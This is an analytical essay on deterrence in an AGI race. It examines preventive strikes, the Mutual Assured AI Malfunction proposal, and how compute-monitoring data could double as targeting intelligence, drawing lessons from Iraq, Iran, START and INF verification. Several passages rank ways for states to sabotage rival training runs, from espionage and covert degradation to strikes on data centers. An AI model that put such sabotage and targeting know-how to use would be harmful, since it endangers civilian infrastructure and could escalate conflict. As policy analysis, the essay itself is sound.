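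A state that lost the race to AGI would therefore still be very hard to invade or coerce, as long as its nuclear forces could survive an attack. This gives it less reason to risk war over a training run. If L were 25 instead of 100 in the strike model, a strike would be worth only about 18 even after an alarm, so no reading would lead to war if the attacker expected to lose 20 by striking. It could also lose much more, since an attack on a nuclear power's territory might escalate.

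Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other will attack. He also expects that AGI could make conventional weapons better at finding their targets. His argument casts more doubt on the motive for a preventive attack than on the motive for a preemptive one.

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman make the opposite assumption, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including a way around nuclear deterrence. A rival would then have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. They report that in one war game about an AI race, the players who had fallen behind regularly went to war. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do. If the assumption is right, an agreement would be more valuable, but a strike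 would also be more tempting.

Karl Mueller, who writes on preventive attack in the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the facts. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain complete dominance may attack, even if Fearon's reasoning is sound. Mueller cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders entered a disastrous war out of desperation. He therefore advises the United States, if it is ahead, not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, though he doubts that the government could drown out companies trying to attract investors.

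Mueller thinks an AI race leads to war only if leaders acquire a reason to attack and deterrence fails to stop them. He thinks deterrence would probably prevent a large attack by one great power on another, because the harm to the attacker would be obvious. China might not want to stop American progress, because it could copy American companies' work and try to put it to better use. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from catching up. Mueller cites a 2025 RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on this possibility.

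Small or secret attacks are harder to deter. Mueller points out that a state with little to lose from an attack may try it even if it is unlikely to succeed, and that threats of retaliation are weak if the attacker expects to remain unknown. In the strike model, the expected gain from an attack is about 3.5 even after a clean reading, so sabotage is still worthwhile if the attacker would lose only 2 by trying it. Monitoring that reassures a government enough to prevent a bombing might therefore not prevent a cyberattack on the same cluster.

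Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack into three strategies. A state can protect its AI projects (or weaken its rival's forces first), threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival. He recommends a mixture but warns that some measures conflict. A state cannot both conceal a cluster and reassure its rival by being open about it, and the missiles that make a threat of retaliation credible can look like preparations for a first strike.

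Other measures have fewer drawbacks. Backup capacity makes an attack less useful without threatening anyone, though it costs money. Better ways to trace secret attacks also strengthen deterrence. A more radical idea is to reassure a rival by deliberately leaving data centers vulnerable, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal for deterrence through threatened sabotage. Mueller says this would be difficult for the United States because its AI infrastructure is large, partly duplicated and mostly privately owned.

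## Can deterrence by threatened sabotage be stable if it depends on these sensors?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deliberately uses the military value of monitoring data, which arms-control proposals treat as an unwanted side effect. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes MAIM as a standoff in which no state dares to seek dominance through AI, because its rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

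### How the threat is meant to work

A state that built superintelligence might be able to dictate terms to every other country if it kept control of it, and could endanger them all if it didn't. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to use sabotage to prevent either outcome. They argue that MAIM already describes the world and needs no long treaty negotiations, provided states recognize their situation. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney also reads the argument as a forecast of what great powers will do.

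The paper orders the possible attacks from least to most severe. The last column of the table gives a rough judgment of what an attacker would need to know for each one.

| Step | Examples from the paper | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Who works on the project |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | Which cluster runs the job, and a way into its software |
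| Overt cyberattack | Deleting code, disrupting a data center or its power plant | Which cooling and power systems the cluster depends on |
| Physical attack | Striking a data center or its power plant | Where the cluster is and how far the run has progressed |
| Broader hostilities | Attacking many data centers, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Little about any single cluster |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They compare covert sabotage to Stuxnet, a computer worm that delayed Iran's uranium enrichment program by damaging centrifuges but did not end it. Sabotaging a training run might also only delay the developer, unless the damage had spread unnoticed to the saved copies of the model.

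The deterrent depends on what a state expects when it considers a bid for dominance. The bid pays only if

(1 − d × m) × V > C

- d is the chance that rivals detect the project in time.
- m is the chance that their sabotage then stops it.
- V is the value of success.
- C is the cost of the bid.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that V is 100, C is 40 and m is 0.8. If d is 0.9, the bid is worth 28, which is less than C, so the state does not start. If d is 0.6, the bid is worth 52 and the state goes ahead. Dual-use sensing is part of how MAIM works because it can raise both d and m. A saboteur can use the same chip log to detect a new training run and to identify which cluster to attack.

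MAIM is less like MAD than its name suggests. Under MAD, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, so each side can leave its weapons unused as long as the other does. Under MAIM, a state has to attack first, based on its judgment of what a rival's project will become. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if any rival believes the risk is unacceptable. If three rivals monitored a project, each with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year would be 14 percent.

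### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The paper recommends that governments make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that a rival does not mistake a cyberattack on one training run for the start of a war. Each side would then know how the other might respond to a sensor reading, though this would not change what the sensors can detect. A developer could also learn how far it can go before anyone attacks. A government that has promised to act on a particular reading will find it harder to ignore that reading when it doubts its accuracy.

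The ability to carry out a cyberattack is also hard to demonstrate. A government can parade a missile and still use it later, but if it reveals a way into a rival's data center, the owner will close it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the outcomes of training runs are hard to predict even without bugs, which would help to hide an attack. Concealment reduces the risk of retaliation but weakens deterrence, because a developer that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It would be more dangerous if a developer whose run failed by accident suspected sabotage, because its government might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

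Another measure is to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians. Remote sites would probably also be easier to monitor, since there would be fewer nearby buildings to interfere with heat or electricity readings. But remote siting could make an attack more likely, because the attacker could identify the target more confidently and expect less outrage afterward. In the strike model from the previous section, an attack after a lost signal was worth 24 to the attacker, less than the expected loss of 30. If moving the data center reduced that loss to 20, a lost signal would be enough to justify an attack.

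Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify their data centers. They compare this to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even a rumor of such a project could alarm a rival. But a ban would leave commercial sites exposed to attackers with no interest in superintelligence, as Amazon's were in the Gulf.

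Transparency affects monitoring and targeting most directly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and that inspections would help states avoid sabotaging data centers that only run consumer services. They model this on the Open Skies Treaty, whose members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments.

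Inspections would not always make an innocent host safer, because they can make an attack more likely to succeed, as in the strike model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a mistaken attack is 10 percent without inspections, and that inspections raise the attack's chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. The host is then safer only if inspections reduce the chance of a mistaken attack to below 6.25 percent.

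Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect code and commands on site and report only whether the developer is complying. This would reassure a rival without revealing much about the site. They call the idea speculative but increasingly plausible.

### What if the decisive advance is not visible?

MAIM assumes that a state can recognize a dangerous project in time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this will be harder than the MAIM paper admits. Chips, compute and data centers are imperfect measures of progress, because new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from data may matter as much. Its example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model with much less infrastructure than leading American models had needed, and it surprised officials in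 Washington. R1 gave China no decisive advantage, though, so it is only partial evidence that a state could build superintelligence unnoticed.

Sensor data can lead a state to overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. AI Frontiers describes a scenario where American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing ahead, when it is actually preparing a national cloud service. Washington might then sabotage a harmless project. Or American agencies might miss a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had an overwhelming lead.

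Better compute data would not solve this problem. Suppose an observer expects a training run to produce a decisive model on day 30. If the developer's algorithms are three times as efficient as the observer believes, the model arrives on day 10. If they are a third as efficient, it arrives on day 90. A government determined not to act too late would have to attack by day 10, even though the model might still be 80 days away. Chip logs could show exactly how many operations the cluster had performed by then, which would help more with timing an attack than with deciding whether to launch one. They would not narrow the range of dates, because the uncertainty is about the algorithms.

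AI Frontiers warns that a breakthrough could come too quickly for espionage or inspections to detect it, and that dozens of teams at different sites are harder to watch than one central project. Each government would also know that its rival could not monitor it reliably, so one that feared a mistaken attack might strike preemptively.

The value of a breakthrough is also difficult to observe. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on policy exercises in which China might be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as people on a wide variety of tasks. Participants' views on the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered responses that could undermine crisis stability. They wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether such an advantage would last, but a sensor on a cluster cannot measure that.

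Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by proposing that, in addition to hardware sensors, states use spies to follow developers' projects and scientists. They claim that one undisclosed flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Intercepted messages could reveal a new algorithm that satellites would not detect. They also favor cyberattacks that disrupt a project with little diplomatic fallout, which would make a mistaken attack less harmful. But a government that expects mistakes to do little harm may also take less care to avoid them.

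AI Frontiers points out that a spy sent to judge a rival's progress can also steal the means to match it, so more spying could speed up the race. The article also describes security at Western laboratories as lax and Chinese laboratories as probably much harder to infiltrate. China might therefore be fairly well informed about American projects, while the United States would have to guess about Chinese ones.

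### Would a losing state accept mutual damage?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND object that a state losing the AI race may be willing to accept attacks on its own data centers in return for damaging its rival's. Falling behind in an arms race is no reason to start a nuclear war, because the war would destroy both countries, but attacks on data centers would leave both governments in place and might improve the trailing state's position.

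Suppose the leader is three months from a decisive model and the laggard is 15 months away. The laggard attacks the leader's clusters, the leader retaliates in kind, and both need two years to rebuild. The leader is now 27 months from its goal and the laggard 39. The laggard has gained two years to negotiate, steal the leader's methods or find better ones. Attacking becomes more attractive as the leader approaches success, so sensors that detect rapid progress could provoke an attack.

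*Superintelligence Strategy* implies an answer to this objection. If the laggard is willing to suffer damage, its threat is credible, and a sensible leader will not bid for dominance. This works only if the leader can stop short of the danger point and convince others that it has. If that point is unclear, the leader may pass it by accident, or the laggard may believe that the leader has passed it. The leader might also conclude that it must disable the laggard's missiles or hackers first.

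Frelinger and Mueller, also writing for RAND, propose almost the opposite strategy, which they call AGI Rideout. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient to attack and develop defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A rival has less reason to strike a resilient industry, whatever the rival's sensors show. But MAIM depends on data centers remaining vulnerable, so a government could not fully pursue both strategies.

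### The CNAS report

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, whose lead author is Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report assumes for the sake of analysis that AGI is imminent or already exists. It argues that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power. It also finds that China's AI community, unlike Silicon Valley, does not yet have AGI as its main goal and may never have it.

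The executive summary advises the United States to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, but does not recommend a strike. It also calls for a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems. CNAS acknowledges that AGI's arrival may be "neither discrete nor observable", which would make it hard for an intervening government to know when to act. The summary also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first.

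Press accounts focus on the report's discussion of attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the report's claim that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" and its description of missile and bomb attacks as "the most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. According to Dir.bg's Bulgarian article *Съветник на Обама*, Stokes argues that states already tolerate cyberattacks to some extent as conduct short of war, whereas bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

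These quotations describe and rank the options. TechRadar's headline presents them as advice to bomb. Its article also says the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but CNAS explicitly declines to judge whether AGI will emerge. The headline of Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, is closer to the recommendation for an exercise.

At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other bodies should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such action, according to 华侨网's Chinese-language article *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. He also admitted that for decades American intelligence agencies had not been organized to obtain technological secrets by espionage. If so, the United States lacks much of the information that a MAIM strategy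 would require.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, warned that a strike on Chinese data centers could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it extremely reckless to attack the centers over how China might use them in the future.

### How China received it

An editorial in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's ties to the US government and suggested that such ideas could become policy. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a "strategic threat". 华侨网 was more careful to note that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but still argued that the public discussion had poisoned the atmosphere.

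The editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, since Global Times often criticizes Washington harshly. But it does show that a Chinese audience has already interpreted American planning for AGI as preparation for an attack. Officials in Beijing could draw a similar conclusion about monitoring without thinking a strike is likely. The CNAS summary's proposal to track the inputs to AGI comes immediately before its proposal to rehearse an intervention, so a Chinese planner could reasonably assume the tracking would support the intervention.

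### Would a host still agree to monitoring?

Monitoring that needs China's consent, such as network taps and chip logs, would also help an attacker most. If China expects its disclosures to be used to plan a strike, it has good reason to refuse to make them. The United States would have the same reason if it expected China to threaten sabotage.

Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that refusing inspection is also dangerous, because a rival that cannot inspect may assume the worst. The threat of sabotage should therefore be best at winning cooperation from hosts with little to hide. If a host has too few chips for a very large training run, an inventory can show this and may remove the motive for an attack. But if a host is close to a model that would give it a decisive advantage, full disclosure would confirm its rival's fears and help the rival choose a target, so the host may prefer to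 scatter its clusters or finish the run quickly.

MAIM also conflicts with the reference agreement, although the two could use the same sensors. The agreement requires each side to believe that the other will use the inspectors' reports only to judge compliance, while MAIM requires each to believe that the other will attack if the reports look bad enough. A government cannot credibly promise both about the same data. It could offer to base its sabotage plans only on what its own satellites and spies collect, but the host could not check whether the planners had also read the inspectors' reports.

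## What happened when earlier arms-control monitoring also had military uses?

A host country that fears inspectors' reports will reach military planners can cite Iraq, where American intelligence agencies used United Nations inspections to collect material unrelated to disarmament. But rivals have also found ways to count each other's missiles without making them easier to destroy, and every January India and Pakistan tell each other where their nuclear plants are.

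### Three inspections or seven?

The 1963 test-ban talks failed over underground tests, the only kind that seemed to require inspectors on the ground. In 1958 a conference of experts had concluded that 170 control posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The United States also wanted to send teams to the sites of suspicious tremors.

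American officials first asked for about 20 inspections a year to sample 20 percent of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors annually. If ten of the 100 were secret tests, inspectors chose sites at random, and inspecting a test site always exposed the test, seven inspections would have a 53 percent chance of catching at least one test, and three would have a 27 percent chance. Both figures are probably too low, because inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious sites.

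Both governments shifted considerably on the number of inspections. Moscow offered three in August 1960, then withdrew the offer in November 1961 and said the West only wanted to send "NATO spies", according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Khrushchev returned to two or three in December 1962, partly because he believed an American negotiator had said that two to four might be enough. The negotiator said he had mentioned only eight to ten, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). Washington came down to seven, and President Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six.

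Kennedy also tried to limit what inspectors could learn on the way to a site. He offered to accept any reasonable security precautions during the journey, provided the inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place and could inspect a small area freely. But he would not confine inspections to earthquake zones, because a tremor elsewhere would be more suspicious. He admitted that such a tremor might occur beside a highly sensitive defense installation and called this "a real problem".

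In April 1963, Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections and leave the procedures for later, while the Western governments wanted to settle most of the procedures first, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The order mattered because the procedures would determine how much each inspection revealed.

Khrushchev withdrew all inspections on 15 July. Harriman, the American envoy, reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev compared American promises not to spy to a cat's promise to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. When Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, Khrushchev answered that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head.

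He still accepted automatic seismic stations. He also offered to admit Western inspectors to railroad junctions, airfields and ports in agreed zones, in return for similar access for Soviet inspectors, so that neither side could mass troops for a surprise attack. Missile bases would have been off limits. But he refused inspectors who might have to go almost anywhere in the country at short notice.

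No inspection ever took place, so nobody can say whether the United States would have misused one, but Khrushchev's suspicion had some basis. Burr and Montford found that a wish to open Soviet society to outside observers significantly influenced the Eisenhower administration's policy on inspections. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have found his country "in a relatively weak position". His worry therefore went beyond the location of particular targets to the country's overall weakness, which is harder to hide from inspectors than a single building.

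Besides espionage, another obstacle to a ban was that military leaders in both countries wanted to continue testing. Daley also recalls that American opponents of a ban stressed a real method of evasion, exploding a bomb in a large cavity to muffle the tremor, and treated any chance that it might work as reason enough to reject a ban. The treaty signed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which national sensors could monitor. It came into force on 10 October, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Underground tests, which the treaty did not ban, became routine.

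### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected the nuclear program, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest. Iraq had just lost a war and had little choice, unlike the parties to the reference agreement.

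UNSCOM's remote monitoring system resembled some proposals for monitoring data centers. Cameras and logs of electricity use eventually covered more than 300 weapons sites and research facilities, according to Gellman (1999) in The Washington Post. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the camera images to Baghdad almost immediately.

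The American government has admitted to part of the intelligence collection that took place through UNSCOM, the UN commission inspecting Iraq's weapons. To learn how Iraq hid its weapons, UNSCOM asked for help in listening to the security services that moved them. In 1996 and 1997 inspectors made recordings with commercial radio equipment, and couriers took them to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). In March 1998 UNSCOM adopted a more secret American system. Only a handful of people from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand had full access to it (Weiner, 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*).

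In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed interception equipment at UNSCOM's request. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that American agencies gave the parts of the recordings about weapons to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy, and kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for this, because the units that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein. Any recording that helped UNSCOM find weapons could therefore also help someone find him.

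A more serious allegation remains unproven. Gellman's anonymous sources said that American technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera relays and used them to intercept ordinary army communications, without telling Butler or his predecessor, Rolf Ekeus. The officials involved had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery was unlikely and the intelligence was worth the risk. Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relays apart and should have noticed the antennas. The White House would not say whether UNSCOM had known about the spying, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*.

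### Did the inspections help to choose targets?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days from 16 December 1998, in Operation Desert Fox. According to the Arms Control Association, they ordered the attack on 13 December, expecting a report from UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, that Iraq was not cooperating. UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the bombing. Defense Secretary William Cohen said the aims were to reduce Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction, to limit the threat to its neighbors and to show the consequences of defying international obligations, according to the Defense Department's *Defense Policy on Iraq* (1999).

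The target list only partly fits those aims. The defense analyst William Arkin studied the list and consulted almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew the plans. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he counted 49 of 100 targets connected with the regime, including palaces, secret police and guard units, and only 13 connected with forbidden weapons or missiles. He claims that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used.

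No official inquiry has confirmed that monitoring data was used to choose bombing targets. TIME reported that American officials conceded that hidden listening devices had recorded details of possible targets, but called the contribution incremental. According to a Boston Globe article republished by the Global Policy Forum, it was unclear whether the intelligence had guided which targets were selected. The data probably helped the planners to some extent, since the United States had it and bombed the organizations it described, but nobody outside the American government can say how much.

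Arkin's account also suggests why such data would have been valuable. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, wanted to bomb only sites that his staff had identified with great certainty. UNSCOM cameras covered all the suspected missile facilities, and its inspectors had listed equipment that Iraq could not replace. Planners could not identify with the same certainty the sites where Iraq might be making chemical or biological weapons, so they left those sites off the target list. If Arkin is right, inspections helped planners more in judging what a site did and how much its loss would harm Iraq than in finding it.

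The affair did lasting damage to monitoring. Iraq did not readmit weapons inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was already preparing for war. In March 1999, a UN panel had found that most of Iraq's banned weapons programs no longer existed, but that important gaps remained, especially for biological weapons. The panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors where possible, instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. This would have weakened the link between inspectors and national intelligence services, but the UN would still have needed those services for satellite images and tips.

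### Iran and the IAEA

The IAEA monitors Iran to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors measured uranium stocks and visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, where centrifuges raise the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs use. Iran accepted more cameras and instruments under a 2015 nuclear deal, but it ended much of this extra monitoring in 2021 and 2022, after the United States left the deal.

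Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency learned how many centrifuges each Iranian plant was running, how its halls were laid out and how much enriched uranium Iran had. The agency's quarterly reports gave much of this information to member governments and soon became public. The reports helped governments judge whether Iran was complying, but military planners could also use them to work out which plant mattered most.

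Iranian officials have long accused the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of helping their enemies. In September 2012 the head of Iran's atomic energy organization, Fereydoun Abbasi, who had survived a bomb attack two years earlier, told the IAEA's general conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. He said explosives had cut the power lines to the Fordow enrichment plant in August and that inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next day. The timing does not show that the inspectors knew about the sabotage. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists. The IAEA rejects the charge of collusion, and no independent investigation has confirmed it.

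On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed Fordow, Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran said the agency's findings had prepared the way for the attacks. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, replied that his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

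There is no public evidence that inspectors in Iran secretly supplied targeting data, and the attackers had other sources. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, the American, British and French leaders had announced the existence of Fordow in 2009, and Israeli agents had stolen part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Planners could also read the IAEA's public reports. In Iraq, by contrast, the American government admitted using the inspections to collect intelligence.

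After the attacks the agency knew much less. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July, and the remaining inspectors left two days later. A September agreement in Cairo was meant to restore access, but Iran ended it in November, after UN sanctions returned and the IAEA board passed another critical resolution. By then inspectors had visited some undamaged facilities but none of the three bombed sites. The agency could no longer verify the location of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, which it had estimated at 440.9 kilograms before the war. It still had no access to the bombed sites when the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026.

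### Satellites over missile silos

In May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Both agreements allowed each side to use its own satellites and other national technical means to verify compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately conceal anything in ways that impeded verification, though the concealment rule did not require changes to existing construction practices.

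Analysts could use the same photographs to count missile silos and to give missile planners their coordinates, and the agreements did not try to separate these uses. Both governments could tolerate this because the satellites were already overhead and because each kept missiles on submarines, which the satellites could not track at sea. Because of those submarines, even a perfect map of the other side's silos would not have let either government attack without fear of retaliation.

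The rule led to disputes but did not collapse. In 1973 the Soviet Union complained to a joint commission about shelters that covered American silos during construction work, and the next year the United States complained there about growing Soviet concealment. The State Department told the Senate in 1978 that the concealment had stopped growing in early 1975.

### One missile, 23 shelters

By the late 1970s, planners in Washington feared that accurate Soviet warheads could destroy most American missile silos. In response, President Jimmy Carter planned to hide 200 new MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah, with a group of 23 shelters for each missile. Crews would move each missile, or a dummy that looked the same to Soviet sensors, among the shelters in its group.

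Hiding each missile among a group of shelters created a verification problem, because the Soviet Union might suspect that every shelter held a missile. The designers planned to assemble the missiles where satellites could see them, deliver each one to its group along a special road, and then close the road with barriers. Crews could open ports in the shelter roofs to let satellites see inside. They could then shuffle the missile and dummies again, so the Soviet Union would know how many missiles there were but not which shelter held each one.

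If a warhead destroys the shelter it is aimed at 80 percent of the time, one warhead fired at a group of 23 shelters hiding a single missile has a 3.5 percent chance of destroying the missile. An attacker needs 23 warheads, one for each shelter, to raise that chance to 80 percent. The Soviet Union could have built more warheads, so the plan worked best if a treaty also limited them.

Ronald Reagan canceled the shelters in October 1981, after strong opposition in Nevada and Utah and complaints about the cost. The plan is evidence that engineers thought they could let others count the missiles without revealing their locations. Nobody tested whether Soviet analysts would have trusted the count or could have found the real missiles from small differences in heat or vibration.

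### Counting missiles that move

The 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) put a similar idea into practice. The Soviet Union had mounted missiles on trucks, which made them hard to find and therefore hard to count. The treaty required each side to base its truck-mounted launchers in restricted areas of at most five square kilometers, with up to ten launchers in each. The launchers could move within a surrounding deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers.

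A party could ask the other to display mobile launchers so that its satellites could observe them. Within 12 hours, crews had to open the garage roofs and move the launchers at least halfway out. A party could make only seven requests a year, and each could cover only one base and no more than 10 percent of the other side's mobile launchers, so no single request could expose the whole force. American inspectors also counted missiles as they left the factory at Votkinsk, which revealed how many Russia was producing but not where each one went.

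Under the treaty, either side could disperse its forces in a crisis to protect them. It had to notify the other side, and could then suspend inspections and displays until the dispersal ended. Monitoring was therefore weakest when a surprise attack was most likely, but because the treaty allowed the suspension, the loss of access did not by itself indicate cheating. This provision is a useful precedent for the lost signals in the strike model. However, dispersal did not change a mobile missile, whereas a developer who suspended compute monitoring for seven weeks could finish training a model in that time.

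START I lasted until 2009. Neither side used its dispersal exception in a real crisis, so the treaty's most relevant rule is untested. START I's eventual successor, New START, expired in February 2026.

### A detector for one question

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked very similar inside its launch canister. Inspectors had to tell the two apart without opening the canister or learning the design of Soviet warheads, so they used a neutron detector. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the detector as a creative solution to a verification problem.

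An SS-20 missile carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors measured the neutrons outside the missile's canister and compared them with reference readings. The readings could reveal little else because they recorded only how many neutrons arrived at each point, not an image of the warhead. Later proposals for zero-knowledge warhead checks are designed to reveal even less.

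By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. The detector contributed only modestly to this, alongside data exchanges, factory monitoring and hundreds of inspections. It worked because the question was narrow and a physical measurement could clearly settle it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent measurement that could reveal harmful results in advance.

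### Exchanging coordinates

India and Pakistan chose to tell each other where their nuclear sites are. In the mid-1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed Osirak. On 31 December 1988 the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else to do so. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of significant quantities of radioactive material. Each side tells the other the latitude and longitude of these sites every 1 January.

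The agreement came into force in 1991, and the governments have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including after the Kargil war of 1999 and the military crisis of 2001-2002. The lists are secret and there are no inspections. Neither government is known to have attacked a listed site. During four days of missile and drone strikes in May 2025, rumors spread that India had hit a nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but India's air force denied it and the IAEA reported no release of radiation.

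The agreement shows that two hostile governments will disclose sensitive locations if doing so puts those sites off limits to attack, though the lists may be incomplete. The record does not prove that the promise prevented an attack. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and bombing a reactor could spread radiation across the border, so each had other reasons to hold back.

### What the accommodations had in common

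In the strike model's terms, the MX plan and START I were designed to make q, the rival's belief about cheating, more accurate without greatly raising s, the chance that a strike would work. A count from last month can show whether a state has too many missiles, but an attacker cannot use it to locate those missiles today. The INF detector had a similar effect because it identified a missile's type without making permitted missiles easier to find once they had left their bases.

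Other disclosures did raise s, because coordinates make a nuclear plant or a silo easier to hit. Governments accepted this when something else reduced the danger. In 1972 the submarines kept K, the cost of war, high. The treaty between India and Pakistan adds a political penalty to K, since an attacker would break an agreement that also protects its own sites. In Iraq, by contrast, inspections probably raised s for a government that could strike without fearing much retaliation.

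*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* concludes from similar evidence that disclosing data center locations should be manageable. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the superpowers even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The paper also finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems, all of which grew out of weaker ones. The argument about locations is sound but limited, because the superpowers disclosed their bases only after they had acquired forces that could survive without them.

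The balance of power may explain the pattern just as well as the design of the monitoring does. In the successful cases, both rivals could retaliate and do serious harm. Iraq and Iran had no nuclear weapons and were much weaker than the states that attacked them. The United States and China are closer to the successful cases, which makes open misuse of monitoring data less likely. Covert misuse is still possible, and the American officials in Gellman's account went ahead largely because they expected nobody to find out.

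### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a missile truck, which can leave its garage in minutes, a data center cannot move, but its work can be transferred to another data center. A company with ten similar clusters could in principle report its total training without saying which cluster was doing it, much as the MX plan would have hidden one missile among 23 shelters. Empty shelters were cheap compared with missiles, while a spare cluster costs as much as the one in use. Only a company that already has several large clusters busy with other work could hide a run's location this way at a reasonable price.

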